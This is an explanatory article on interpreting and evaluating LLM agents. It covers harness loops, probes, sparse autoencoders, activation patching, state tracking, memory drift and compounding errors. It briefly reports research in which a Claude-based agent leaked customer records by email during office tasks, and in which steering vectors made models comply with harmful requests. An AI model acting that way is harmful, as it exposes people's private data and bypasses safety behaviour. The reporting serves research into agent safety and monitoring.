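# Interpreting language models at work as agents: how state and repeated decisions change what can be measured

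## What an agent run is and how it differs from a benchmark question

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It acts through a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result, and acts again. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run programs, and systems that book flights or fill in forms on websites. The field of evaluation scores how agents behave, while the field of interpretability examines the numbers inside the network to find out how it arrives at an output.

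Both fields developed their methods on fixed prompts with one answer each, which are simpler than an agent run. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most successful explanations of model internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most methods for tracing a computation through a network account for only a single output token. A coding agent, by contrast, can produce many thousands of tokens before anyone knows whether its work is good.

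### The loop

A run (papers often say "trajectory") is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final outcome. In each step of a run, the model reads, decides and acts, and the environment responds. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a file system, a website or a simulated house.

The model produces only text, so it never touches any of these directly. Separate software, called the harness, builds the model's prompt, recognises when the output is a request for a tool, carries out the request and returns the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together, so the score reflects both.

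Aghzal and colleagues put the loop into a compact notation. At step $t$ the environment is in some condition $E_t$. The agent receives an observation of it, converted into tokens $x_t$. Then:

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$$

$$E_{t+1} = f(E_t, a_t)$$

The agent carries forward the history $h_t$, and the rule $u$ combines it with each new observation. The policy $\pi$, which in practice is mostly the language model, picks the action $a_t$. The environment's rules $f$ turn that action into a new condition, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. The same paper lists one more stage, in which the agent compares what happened with what it expected and revises its plan. A plain loop has no separate component for this stage; if it happens at all, it happens while the model works out its next action.

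The equals sign in the second line leaves out the role of chance. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, write the decision as a draw from a probability distribution over actions, given the history. Two runs of the same model on the same task can therefore differ from the first step. Kaur and colleagues also treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which the environment has a full state but the decision-maker gets only partial observations of it. In their kitchen example, an agent has to clean a tomato and put it on the shelf next to the stove. Its first observation mentions a refrigerator, but the agent learns that there is a tomato inside only after it opens the refrigerator.

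The context is the text the model can read at a given step, including its own earlier output. The state is the information about the goal, progress and environment on which the next decision *should* depend. A context can be a hundred pages long and still lack a fact the decision depends on, because part of the state may be stored outside it, in notes or files.

What a context looks like in a working product is clear from Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The first prompt is already long before the user's request appears in it. It opens with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions, followed by text about permissions and a note of the current folder and command shell. The request comes last. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call. If it produces a tool call,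 the harness executes it, appends the model's reasoning, the call and the call's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, a deliberate choice that lets the provider reuse earlier computation. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool, and Bolin notes that hundreds of calls may come before that. (Bolin calls the whole stretch from request to reply a "turn"; other papers use "turn" for a single step.)

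### The same bug as a run and as a question

Suppose a shop's software contains this function, which turns a written price into a number:

```python
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))
```

It handles "3,50", the way much of Europe writes three and a half. A programmer has added a test that expects "1,200.50" to give 1200.5, and the test fails. The agent has been told to fix this.

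At step 1 the agent runs the failing test. The observation is an error message showing that the program could not convert "1.200.50" into a number. At step 2 the agent opens the file and sees the two lines above. At step 3 it edits the function to delete commas instead of turning them into dots, and the tool confirms that it has saved the file. At step 4 the agent runs the whole test suite. The new test passes, but an older one fails because the function now turns "3,50" into 350 instead of 3.5. The agent then edits the function to delete commas only if the text also contains a dot, and runs the tests again to complete the run.

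A single-turn question about the same bug would print the function, the error message and both expected values, and ask for a corrected line. The model would answer and a grader would check the answer. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on making command-line agents safer, formalises such a problem as only a set of inputs and a set of actions. The model produces one action from the input and gets no further feedback. The paper also counts a single isolated tool lookup as single-turn. By that standard, a model using a tool is an agent only if the tool's result comes back to it and shapes further decisions.

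Whoever wrote the question also did much of the work by recognizing that "3,50" matters and putting it in the prompt. The agent was not told this and found out by breaking something. So a model could answer the question correctly every time and still fail the run, for instance by never running the older tests.

From step 2 onwards, the model also reads text it wrote. By step 4, the context contains its own reasoning about commas and its own faulty edit. Single-turn benchmarks give every model the same prompts, which makes both scores and internal activations easy to compare. In a run, two models given the same instruction soon read different texts, and the same happens when one model makes two attempts. If the agent had noted at step 2 that prices never use a decimal comma, every later decision would have had that note as input, which is one way errors build up.

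Single-turn questions can have this property too. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes input for the next. These steps may or may not contribute to the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen, Plaat and van Stein on arithmetic problems, which copied internal activations from a pass with written reasoning into a pass without it. In sufficiently large models, this raised confidence in the solution, so the reasoning did contribute to the answer in those models. The smaller models showed no such link. But chain-of-thought has no environment, so a model that concludes that "deleting the commas satisfies both tests" gets no outside result to contradict it, however long it reasons, whereas the agent that made the same mistake got back the number 350, which contradicted it. Findings about written reasoning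 should carry over to agents where the model is reading its own text, but there is less reason to expect this where the next input comes from outside.

The agent's actions also change the environment. Running the new test gives an error at step 1 and a pass at step 4 because the file has changed. Whether an action is good therefore depends on when the agent takes it. Rerunning the test suite makes sense after an edit but is useless if nothing has changed since the last run. Some changes, such as deleting a file or sending an email, are hard to reverse. The notation above is a simplification, because $f$ lets the environment change only through the agent's action, while a live website or a shared code repository may also change for other reasons.

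Many different runs would have been acceptable. The agent could have opened the file before running anything, searched for every place that uses the function, or rewritten the function from scratch. A single-turn question can also have several accepted answers if a program checks them, but the grader has only one act to judge. For a run, a grader that compares the agent's actions with a reference solution will mark down good work that takes a different route. Even a grader that checks only results can miss a solution nobody foresaw. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. An airline might disagree, but either way the failing mark is weak evidence about whether the model could do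 the task.

Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the shop example, the transcript ends with a message such as "fixed", while the outcome is the final state of the file. Bolin likewise describes a coding agent's main output as the code it leaves on the machine rather than its closing message.

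That outcome is judged only after the run ends. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from reported problems in public Python projects, accepts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Under this rule, the shop run fails if it stops after step 3 and succeeds if it continues, though its first three steps are the same in both cases. The edit in step 3 was wrong, but it also led the agent to the older test. A pass or fail for the whole run doesn't show whether that step was good. Kaur and colleagues point out that a successful run of ten steps may contain six that were poor or irrelevant. They also describe a failed run whose opening steps were sound. An agent built on Llama-2 had to place a roll of paper next to the toilet in AlfWorld, a household simulated in text. It went to the right area and searched the shelves, but then started acting on a drawer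 that did not exist.

*Agent MechSuits* makes a similar point about safety: an action that looks harmless by itself can contribute to harm several steps later, so a judge has to consider the whole run. Interpretability faces a practical difficulty because most of the tools below need labelled examples, and a run has only one label for what may be hundreds of decisions.

### Tools for looking inside the model

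These tools belong to what Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) call "inspective" interpretability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation over several turns in which a model helps a person understand it, rather than the study of agents.

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer passes the text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes, for each token, a long vector of numbers called an activation. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP transforms the information at each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling operation, as Barez and colleagues do, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

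$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(r_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(r'_\ell)$$

where $r'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has added its part. Because everything is addition, the last layer's stream equals the initial representation of the token plus every contribution along the way, and researchers can ask what each layer put in. The amount of material is large. The model that Aghzal and colleagues studied has 28 layers, so a context of 10,000 tokens yields 280,000 residual-stream vectors, before the next step adds more.

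A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off activations. For the shop agent, a researcher could record the activation at the last token before each edit in many runs, label each edit by whether it broke another test, and train a probe to predict the label. A common score for such a detector is the AUC, the chance that it rates a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the label. In an agent, context length is a likely candidate, since troubled runs tend to be long. Barez and colleagues describe a check in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. If it does nearly as well,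 the original score reflects the flexibility of the probe.

A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Training minimises

$$\lVert r - \hat r \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat r$ is the reconstruction, $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using many at once. People, or other models, then look at the passages that activate a feature most and try to name it. Some features turn out clear, such as one for a programming language. The method is fallible, though. According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50 per cent of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may never or almost never activate, several features may encode the same concept, and a second training from a different random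 start can yield different features. A named feature is a hypothesis about the model until someone intervenes on it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested how closely the features a probe relies on match those that affect a model's answer. The model judged factual statements, either truthfully or deceptively. The experiment split the activations just before the answer into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, then ranked them by how heavily a probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. Many features that mattered to the probe had little effect on the answer. A smaller set influenced both, and those are the better candidates for what drives the behaviour. This was a single-turn task with a one-word answer, so there is no reason to assume that the mismatch is any smaller in agents.

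The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into probabilities for the next token. This indicates which output the model is tending towards at that depth. For the shop agent, one could look for the layer at which deleting commas becomes more likely than replacing them. However, middle layers may store information in a form the final step cannot decode, and early layers often produce gibberish. The tuned lens reduces the gibberish by learning a separate translation for each layer. Neither version shows whether the model uses the decoded token in its computation.

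Showing that a direction influences behaviour requires intervening on the model. Steering does this by adding a chosen direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, so that $r$ becomes $r + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers often take $v$ to be the average activation on examples of one behaviour minus the average on examples of another. They have used such directions to make models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. If steering reliably changes the behaviour, the direction has a causal influence on it. This does not establish how the behaviour normally arises, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or act through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Directions that work on one kind of prompt also often fail on another.

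Activation patching is more surgical. It copies an activation from one forward pass (one trip of a text through the network) into another and measures what happens to the output. Van Duijn and colleagues explain it with landmarks. A sentence about where the Eiffel Tower stands leads the model to "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum leads it to "Rome". The researcher processes the Colosseum sentence but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower sentence. The effect is

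$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}{P_{\text{Eiffel}} - P_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "Paris". A value near 1 means that this one activation was enough to bring the answer back. A value near 0 is harder to interpret, since networks often have several routes to the same output and another may have taken over.

Patching requires two texts that match except for one detail. A researcher can get these from an agent by freezing a run. For example, they can take the shop agent's context just after step 4, make a copy in which the older test reports 3.5 instead of 350, and patch between the two. The frozen context is a long single-turn prompt, so every tool described here applies to it. However, the result applies only to that one decision. If the patched model acts differently, the next step has a different file and a different observation, and the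 two runs no longer have matching positions to patch between. This is a large part of why causes inside an agent are hard to trace.

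## Where an agent keeps its state between steps

A model's weights do not change during a run, so anything the agent finds out at one step has to reach later steps as input. That leaves three places to keep state: the context, the activations that the software caches while processing the context, and notes or files outside the model.

### Context, cache and files

The model reads the context through attention whenever it produces a token. People can read the same text, which makes the context the easiest store to inspect. The context loses information when the harness cuts or summarises old passages to save space. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models built for agent work, describes an extreme case on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Once a run has used 30 per cent of the maximum context (just under 60,000 tokens for the M2 model), the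 harness deletes all of the model's replies and all tool results, so the agent continues from little more than its instructions.

The developers treat such deletions as part of the environment. They train the model on whatever text the harness supplies, and that text need not show whether anything has been cut. If the harness deletes a fact without notice, the agent continues as if it had never received it.

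Attention at a new token uses two vectors, a key and a value, from every earlier token at every layer. The cache stores these vectors so that the software doesn't have to compute them again. The text fully determines them. When several training samples share an opening, the system in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* processes that opening once and gets the same activations as if it had processed each sample separately. A provider can therefore discard the cache without losing information, though recomputing it from the text takes time.

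Each token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so later text cannot change them. The shop agent opened the file at step 2, before it had seen that an older test used a decimal comma. Only tokens from step 4 onwards can carry that correction, so a researcher who probes the activations for the file listing may find outdated information. A probe can read the activations provided that the direction it uses does not shift during the conversation. With an open model, researchers can regenerate the activations from a saved transcript if it includes everything the model read.

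An agent needs one action to write a note or file and another to read it back. In a test on machine-learning competitions, the later model M2.7 wrote a memory file and a critique of its own work after each round, then used them to plan the next. The environment can also hold state, as when the shop agent's edit remains on disk even if the context no longer mentions it. But a note has no effect on the model until its text enters the context, and the agent may never open it or may open an outdated version. Although a person can inspect the file at any time, a probe on the model can't detect its contents until the agent reads it.

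Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, measured how much information external memory can lose. They asked the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash 500 questions about long chat histories. It answered 66.6 per cent correctly with the whole history in context, 59.4 per cent with a memory system called Mem0, and 5.6 per cent with another called LightMem, the same as with no memory at all.

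Part of the difficulty is that a store can hold two versions of a fact without marking which is current. In *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) propose labelling every saved piece of work with its status, such as active or superseded, and its dependencies. If a budget limit changes, the system can then identify which plans it has to redo. Their paper, written at the company ThruWire, contains no experiments, but Fan and colleagues built a similar memory system and tested it on their own benchmark. Marking superseded facts raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 17.4 to 29.8 per cent. The finished system scored slightly lower with dependency tracking (36.3 per cent) than without it (37.3 per cent).

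### Keeping or deleting earlier reasoning

A harness also has to decide what to do with the reasoning that a model writes before each action. Let $r_t$ be the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the tool's result. If the harness keeps everything, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the update to the history $\mathcal{H}_t$ as

$$\mathcal{H}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus [\mathrm{assistant}(r_t, a_t)] \oplus [\mathrm{tool}(o_t)]$$

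where $\oplus$ means appending. If it drops the reasoning, the update becomes

$$\mathcal{H}^{\text{drop}}_{t+1} = \mathcal{H}_t \oplus [\mathrm{assistant}(a_t)] \oplus [\mathrm{tool}(o_t)]$$

Under the second rule, the agent can still see its actions and their results, but not why it took those actions. The shop agent would see its faulty edit and the number 350, but would have to work out again that some prices use a decimal comma.

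Many users ran M2 this way without meaning to. MiniMax (2025), in a post published soon after the model's release, traced the problem to a widely used programming interface, OpenAI's Chat Completions, which did not let applications send earlier reasoning back with the next request. The post also compared the two rules on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
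|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes reported software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench | handles customer-service requests | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | searches the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | answers questions using tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | answers research questions | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The technical report of May 2026 describes this ablation without giving figures, and says the gains were particularly large in deep search and software engineering. The published figures support this for search, but the gain for software engineering was the smallest of the five. Perhaps a coding agent loses little because it can recover lost information by reopening its files and rerunning the tests, though the ablation does not test this.

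The comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing state. M2's developers trained it on runs that interleave reasoning with actions, so a history without reasoning is also an unfamiliar kind of text. Replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text would have the same problem. A better comparison would include a second model trained on histories with the reasoning removed. MiniMax also doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, which makes the 2.2-point difference hard to interpret. The 23-point difference on τ²-bench is harder to attribute to such variation. The same weights scored 87 or 64 depending on whether the harness kept old reasoning, so a score published without that detail is a poor measure of the model.

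### State tracking inside the network

Even a complete context rarely includes an explicit description of the current state. If it contains the original file and two edits, the model has to combine them to get the file's current contents. Researchers call this state tracking and mostly study it on puzzles where they know the correct state at every step.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned transformers to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. If the rearrangements are $a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_t$, the state is their product, $s_t = a_0 a_1 \cdots a_t$. With five or more objects, many other tracking problems, including simulating any finite-state machine, reduce to this task.

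The obvious method is to apply the rearrangements one at a time. Each application needs the result of the one before, so in a transformer it takes another layer, and a sequence of 64 needs about 64 layers. But the grouping of the product does not matter, so a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. After layer $\ell$, position $t$ then holds

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t$$

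which is the joint effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. Six layers are enough for 64 of them.

To find out which method the models used, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence. At each layer, they then patched the original activations back in over longer and longer stretches of the sequence. Under the pairwise method, the stretch needed to restore the original answer should double with each layer. Some models showed this pattern. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible answers, and then computed the rest pairwise. None showed signs of step-by-step simulation. Which of the two methods a model learned depended largely on chance, and the method sometimes made a considerable difference on long sequences.

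*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports that some of the models that solved a related puzzle kept running counts of how often each move had occurred, with separate counts for odd and even positions. The answer depends on whether those counts are odd or even, but this could not be decoded before the final layer. Patching in activations from another sequence changed the answers in the way expected if the models used these counts rather than a running state. In a follow-up on two newly trained models, one met all 18 criteria fixed in advance and the other met 14.

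All of these models had been trained on the puzzle itself. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary pretrained models on short English texts about seven boxes. A text might describe putting a watch into Box 1 and removing a jar from Box 2, then end with "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, probes on the model CodeLlama-13B predicted whether a given object was in the named box with nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance was 0.5. Probes for the location of every object mentioned, regardless of which box was named, stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. The model seems to have kept no inventory of all the boxes. It gathered the relevant facts in parallel once the text had named a box, without working through the changes layer by layer.

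This shortcut can cause errors. The models handled removal with a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, instead of detaching it from one box, so they may fail when an object leaves one box and later goes into another. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict errors that existing tests had missed, confirmed them in the models' answers, and corrected some by cancelling the tag.

As with the boxes, a probe placed at the end of an agent's step may find no trace of a fact that the model would retrieve correctly when a decision required it. Failing to find state at one position is therefore poor evidence that the agent has lost it.

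The puzzles also state every change and its effect, whereas an agent's command may alter files that the agent never looks at. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) made the permutation puzzle more realistic by writing it as an interactive programming session, with print statements that occasionally reveal the state. Transformers still failed, while suitable linear recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory as they read, succeeded. But the recurrent networks struggled when the session did not fully show what each action did, as is common in real code. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) concludes that many tasks involving real source code require more state tracking than current language models can represent or have learned.

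An agent can get around this limit by writing the current state into its reasoning and reading it back at the next step, which moves part of the computation from the layers into the text. It can also run the program and look at the result. The puzzles measure what a model can track internally, and a model in a well-designed harness has to do that less often.

### Which result feeds which call

The links between tool calls are another kind of state, one that agents have and the puzzles lack. For example, a customer-service agent looks up a user, receives an ID and passes it to a later call that fetches an order. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tested whether a probe can recover such links from activations.

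Qwen3-32B acted as the agent in the retail part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. A call counted as depending on an earlier one if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier result reappeared in its arguments. The 105 runs gave 1,129 pairs of calls, of which 286 met this criterion. For each pair, a probe received the residual-stream vectors at the end of both calls, averaged over seven layers, and predicted whether the later call depended on the earlier one. Each run was used to test a probe trained on the other runs.

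The probe reached an AUC of 0.869, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.491. Shuffled labels are a weak baseline because customer-service runs follow a routine. A classifier given only the positions of the two calls and the length of the run reached 0.792, and adding the tool names raised this to 0.823. Most of the probe's apparent success can therefore be achieved without the model's activations, which add between 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the baseline.

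They seem to add information about the pattern of links more than about the particular values. When Sun and Kazakov replaced an ID in a tool result with another valid one, the decoded graph hardly changed. When they emptied a tool result, which forced the agent to change its plan, the graph changed clearly. Only 32 of the 120 ID swaps affected a value that a later call needed, so the lack of a clear effect from the swaps is weak evidence by itself, but the same contrast appeared on a second benchmark.

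To test causation, Sun and Kazakov took 80 pairs of cases that differed in a single link and copied activations at the earlier call from one case into the other. At the later call, where they had patched nothing, a probe's output moved slightly towards the copied structure, by 0.008 at layer 57, but the agent's next call never changed. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same result. So information about the link travels forward through the network, but there is no evidence that it determines what the agent does. The shift may also have been too small to change a decision, so the test doesn't rule out an effect.

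The decoding result holds on more than one benchmark. For indirect links, in which one call feeds a second and the second feeds a third, decoding from activations beat decoding from position by about 0.155 on τ-bench, 0.161 on ToolHop and 0.060 on ComplexFuncBench. The advantage disappeared on TaskBench, where the model writes its whole plan at once and the order of the calls reveals the links. The patching result comes only from τ-bench.

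"Dependency" is also defined narrowly here, because the rule for finding it looks only for copied values. The shop agent's last edit depended on the older test's failure, but the rule misses this because the number 350 appears nowhere in the new code. A readable graph doesn't imply competent work either, since the agent completed only 12.5 per cent of its unaltered τ-bench tasks.

### Missing facts and stale facts

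An agent can act on a wrong state because it never obtained the right fact, or because it has the fact in its context but still acts on an old or incomplete version. Fan and colleagues call the second failure state drift. Better search does not help with state drift, because the agent already has the information.

A judge model separates the two by checking each failure against a fixed series of explanations and stopping at the first that fits. It first checks whether the correct fact was in the context. If not, the case is a retrieval failure. The judge then checks whether the reference answer is well defined, whether the agent's answer addresses the question, whether that answer is correct but wrongly formatted, whether the agent should have declined to answer, and whether the agent used the current value but reasoned badly from it. If none of these explains the failure, it counts as drift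 only if the answer matches a stale or misapplied version of a fact that nobody had retracted. A second pass then looks for another explanation for each drift candidate and removes 32 to 47 per cent of them.

The cleanest test used a version of LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations, that always supplies the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and judges from two model families both labelled 16 of those failures as drift. That is 44.4 per cent of the failures but about 5 per cent of the questions. On MemoryArena, which tests agents on linked tasks over several sessions, drift made up 63.5 per cent of failures in shopping, 38.5 per cent in search and 19.0 per cent in travel planning, where agents more often misunderstood what the task required.

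These percentages depend heavily on who does the labelling. On the 36 LongMemEval failures, a DeepSeek judge found drift in 63.9 per cent and GPT-4o in 55.6 per cent. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.37. Fan and colleagues therefore counted only the cases that both judges labelled as drift, but they did this only for LongMemEval, so the MemoryArena figures are less well supported. Two people who labelled 12 deliberately difficult cases found drift in 8.3 and 25 per cent of them, while the judge found it in 50 per cent. The published rates are best read as upper limits. Agreement between judging passes on why the wrong fact had prevailed was close to zero.

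One of the confirmed cases of drift looks like a single misreading of the context rather than the gradual decay of state that the word suggests. A user mentions a small fish tank kept for a friend's child, then a five-gallon tank, and later talks at length about a new 20-gallon one. When asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two instead of three. No information had gone out of date, and the model had the full text in its context, but it missed a brief mention. This is roughly what one would expect if the model gathers facts only when a question arrives, as in the box experiments.

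Fan and colleagues tested a repair applied when the model answers, and their results fit this reading. They had models first list, in order, the values each relevant item had taken, and then apply rules such as letting later values replace earlier ones. On their own benchmark of changing facts, this added 15 to 32 percentage points over a control in which models took equally long notes without that structure. On LongMemEval it helped the weaker of two models, but its effect on the stronger one, DeepSeek, ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 5. Turning on DeepSeek's own reasoning did not help. Accuracy went from 84 to 76 per cent on 50 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

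### Binding drift and commitment drift

An agent can lose track of a goal as well as a fact. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes two ways this can happen, apart from drift that an agent picks up from earlier behaviour in its context. In binding drift, the goal and the object it concerns are both in the context, but the model loses the link between them. For example, the shop agent might still aim to fix the price function but edit a similar one elsewhere. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from later contexts. This would happen if the harness deleted the request and the agent moved on to tidying up code.

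Arjmandi tested the idea with an agent that plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Ordinary program code holds all of the agent's state, and the language model can only submit proposals to it. Two components can be switched off separately: one presents each goal together with its object, and the other stores a plan for the agent to follow. In every condition, the software also computes, without showing it to the model, the plan that the complete system would have chosen. It then scores the agent's actions against that plan. One game, with three runs per condition, gave these results:

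| Condition | Binding errors | Abandonment of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both components on | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Goal–object link off | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plan store off | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both off | undefined | undefined |

The results would support two separate failures if removing the plan store increased only abandonment and removing the link increased only binding errors. Only the first happened. Binding errors stayed at zero throughout, including on a second game, because the program code checks which object each action hits and gives the model no chance to get it wrong. Arjmandi acknowledges this and does not claim a two-way separation.

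The jump in abandonment from 0 to 1 is also less informative than it looks. The score counts departures from a plan that the agent no longer has once the store is switched off, so departures were to be expected. The result does show that the model did not arrive at the same plan without the store, but the score was defined in only two of the three runs. The system completed no level in any of its 52 runs across all conditions, so the runs cannot show whether keeping to the plan would have helped.

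With both the plan store and the link off, the agent almost never got far enough to have a plan. It formed a usable hypothesis about the game in none of four runs, compared with two of three when only the plan store was off and three of three when only the link was off. If this pattern held in larger samples, it would suggest that the two components support each other, which would be evidence against their failures being independent.

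The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair, since anyone can search the context for the goal and restore it if it is missing. Testing whether the failures are separate would require an agent whose model has to match goals to objects by itself. If they are separate, deleting the goal should make the agent abandon the task without confusing objects, and placing a long stretch of text between the goal and the object should make it confuse objects without abandoning the task. Labelling transcripts is unlikely to replace this test, because the judges of state drift agreed so little on causes.

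## How errors build up over a run and how runs are scored

An agent that acts on a stale fact or loses its goal takes a wrong step. How often wrong steps lead to failed runs depends on the number of steps and on what the agent does after a mistake. Analyses usually start with a formula that accounts only for the number of steps.

### The compounding model

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the run. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability $p \times p$, and a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

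$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes 37 per cent of 100-step runs, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes 90 per cent of them. Setting $p^n$ equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the length at which success falls to that rate:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, this is 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. When $p$ is close to 1, the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can handle runs ten times as long. (The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks every step, since its false alarms also add up.)

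Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Each doubling of the half-success length requires a smaller gain in reliability than the last. For the length to rise from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, reliability has to rise from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 per cent.

The chance that every step succeeds equals the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, whether or not the steps are independent. The formula's strong assumptions are that this chance stays the same throughout the run and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. Long runs succeed more often than the formula predicts if the agent can repair mistakes, and less often if its reliability falls during the run.

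### Repairing mistakes

The formula would count the shop agent's run as a failure because of its faulty edit, although the agent later fixed it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then do lasting damage, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, the agent completes 90 per cent of 100-step runs, compared with 37 per cent without repairs.

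There is some evidence that failing runs can be rescued partway through. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a second model to watch a search agent and step in when it strayed from its task. In one example, the agent's first search identified the actress it needed, but it then ran three more searches on the same film. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor stepped in 0.93 times per task on average and raised the score by 6.66 points, compared with 1.84 for an untrained supervisor. Because the corrections came from a second model, which may have contributed knowledge of its own, the result is little evidence of how often agents recover without help.

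Some runs also fail even though no single step looks wrong. In *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026), Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails a summary with the raw data still in it. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. By their count, every run on communication tasks ended in a safety violation, compared with 3 per cent of runs on debugging tasks. The figure for communication tasks may be too high, because their classifier was based on which tools the agent used and could not detect whether private data had been properly removed from an email.

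The same data show that a step depends on more than the situation just before it. Dhodapkar and Pishori sorted situations into five levels of risk. They predicted the next level correctly 75.3 per cent of the time from the current level alone, and 83.6 per cent of the time from the current level and the two before it. Part of that gain may come from the coarseness of the levels, which group very different situations together.

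### How errors in the context cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each step, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

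All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet by step 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Reliability per step started near 100 per cent and fell as the run went on, although a constant reliability of about 95.5 per cent would have produced the same result at step 15. A step counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had, so the decline was not just one wrong total making all the later ones wrong.

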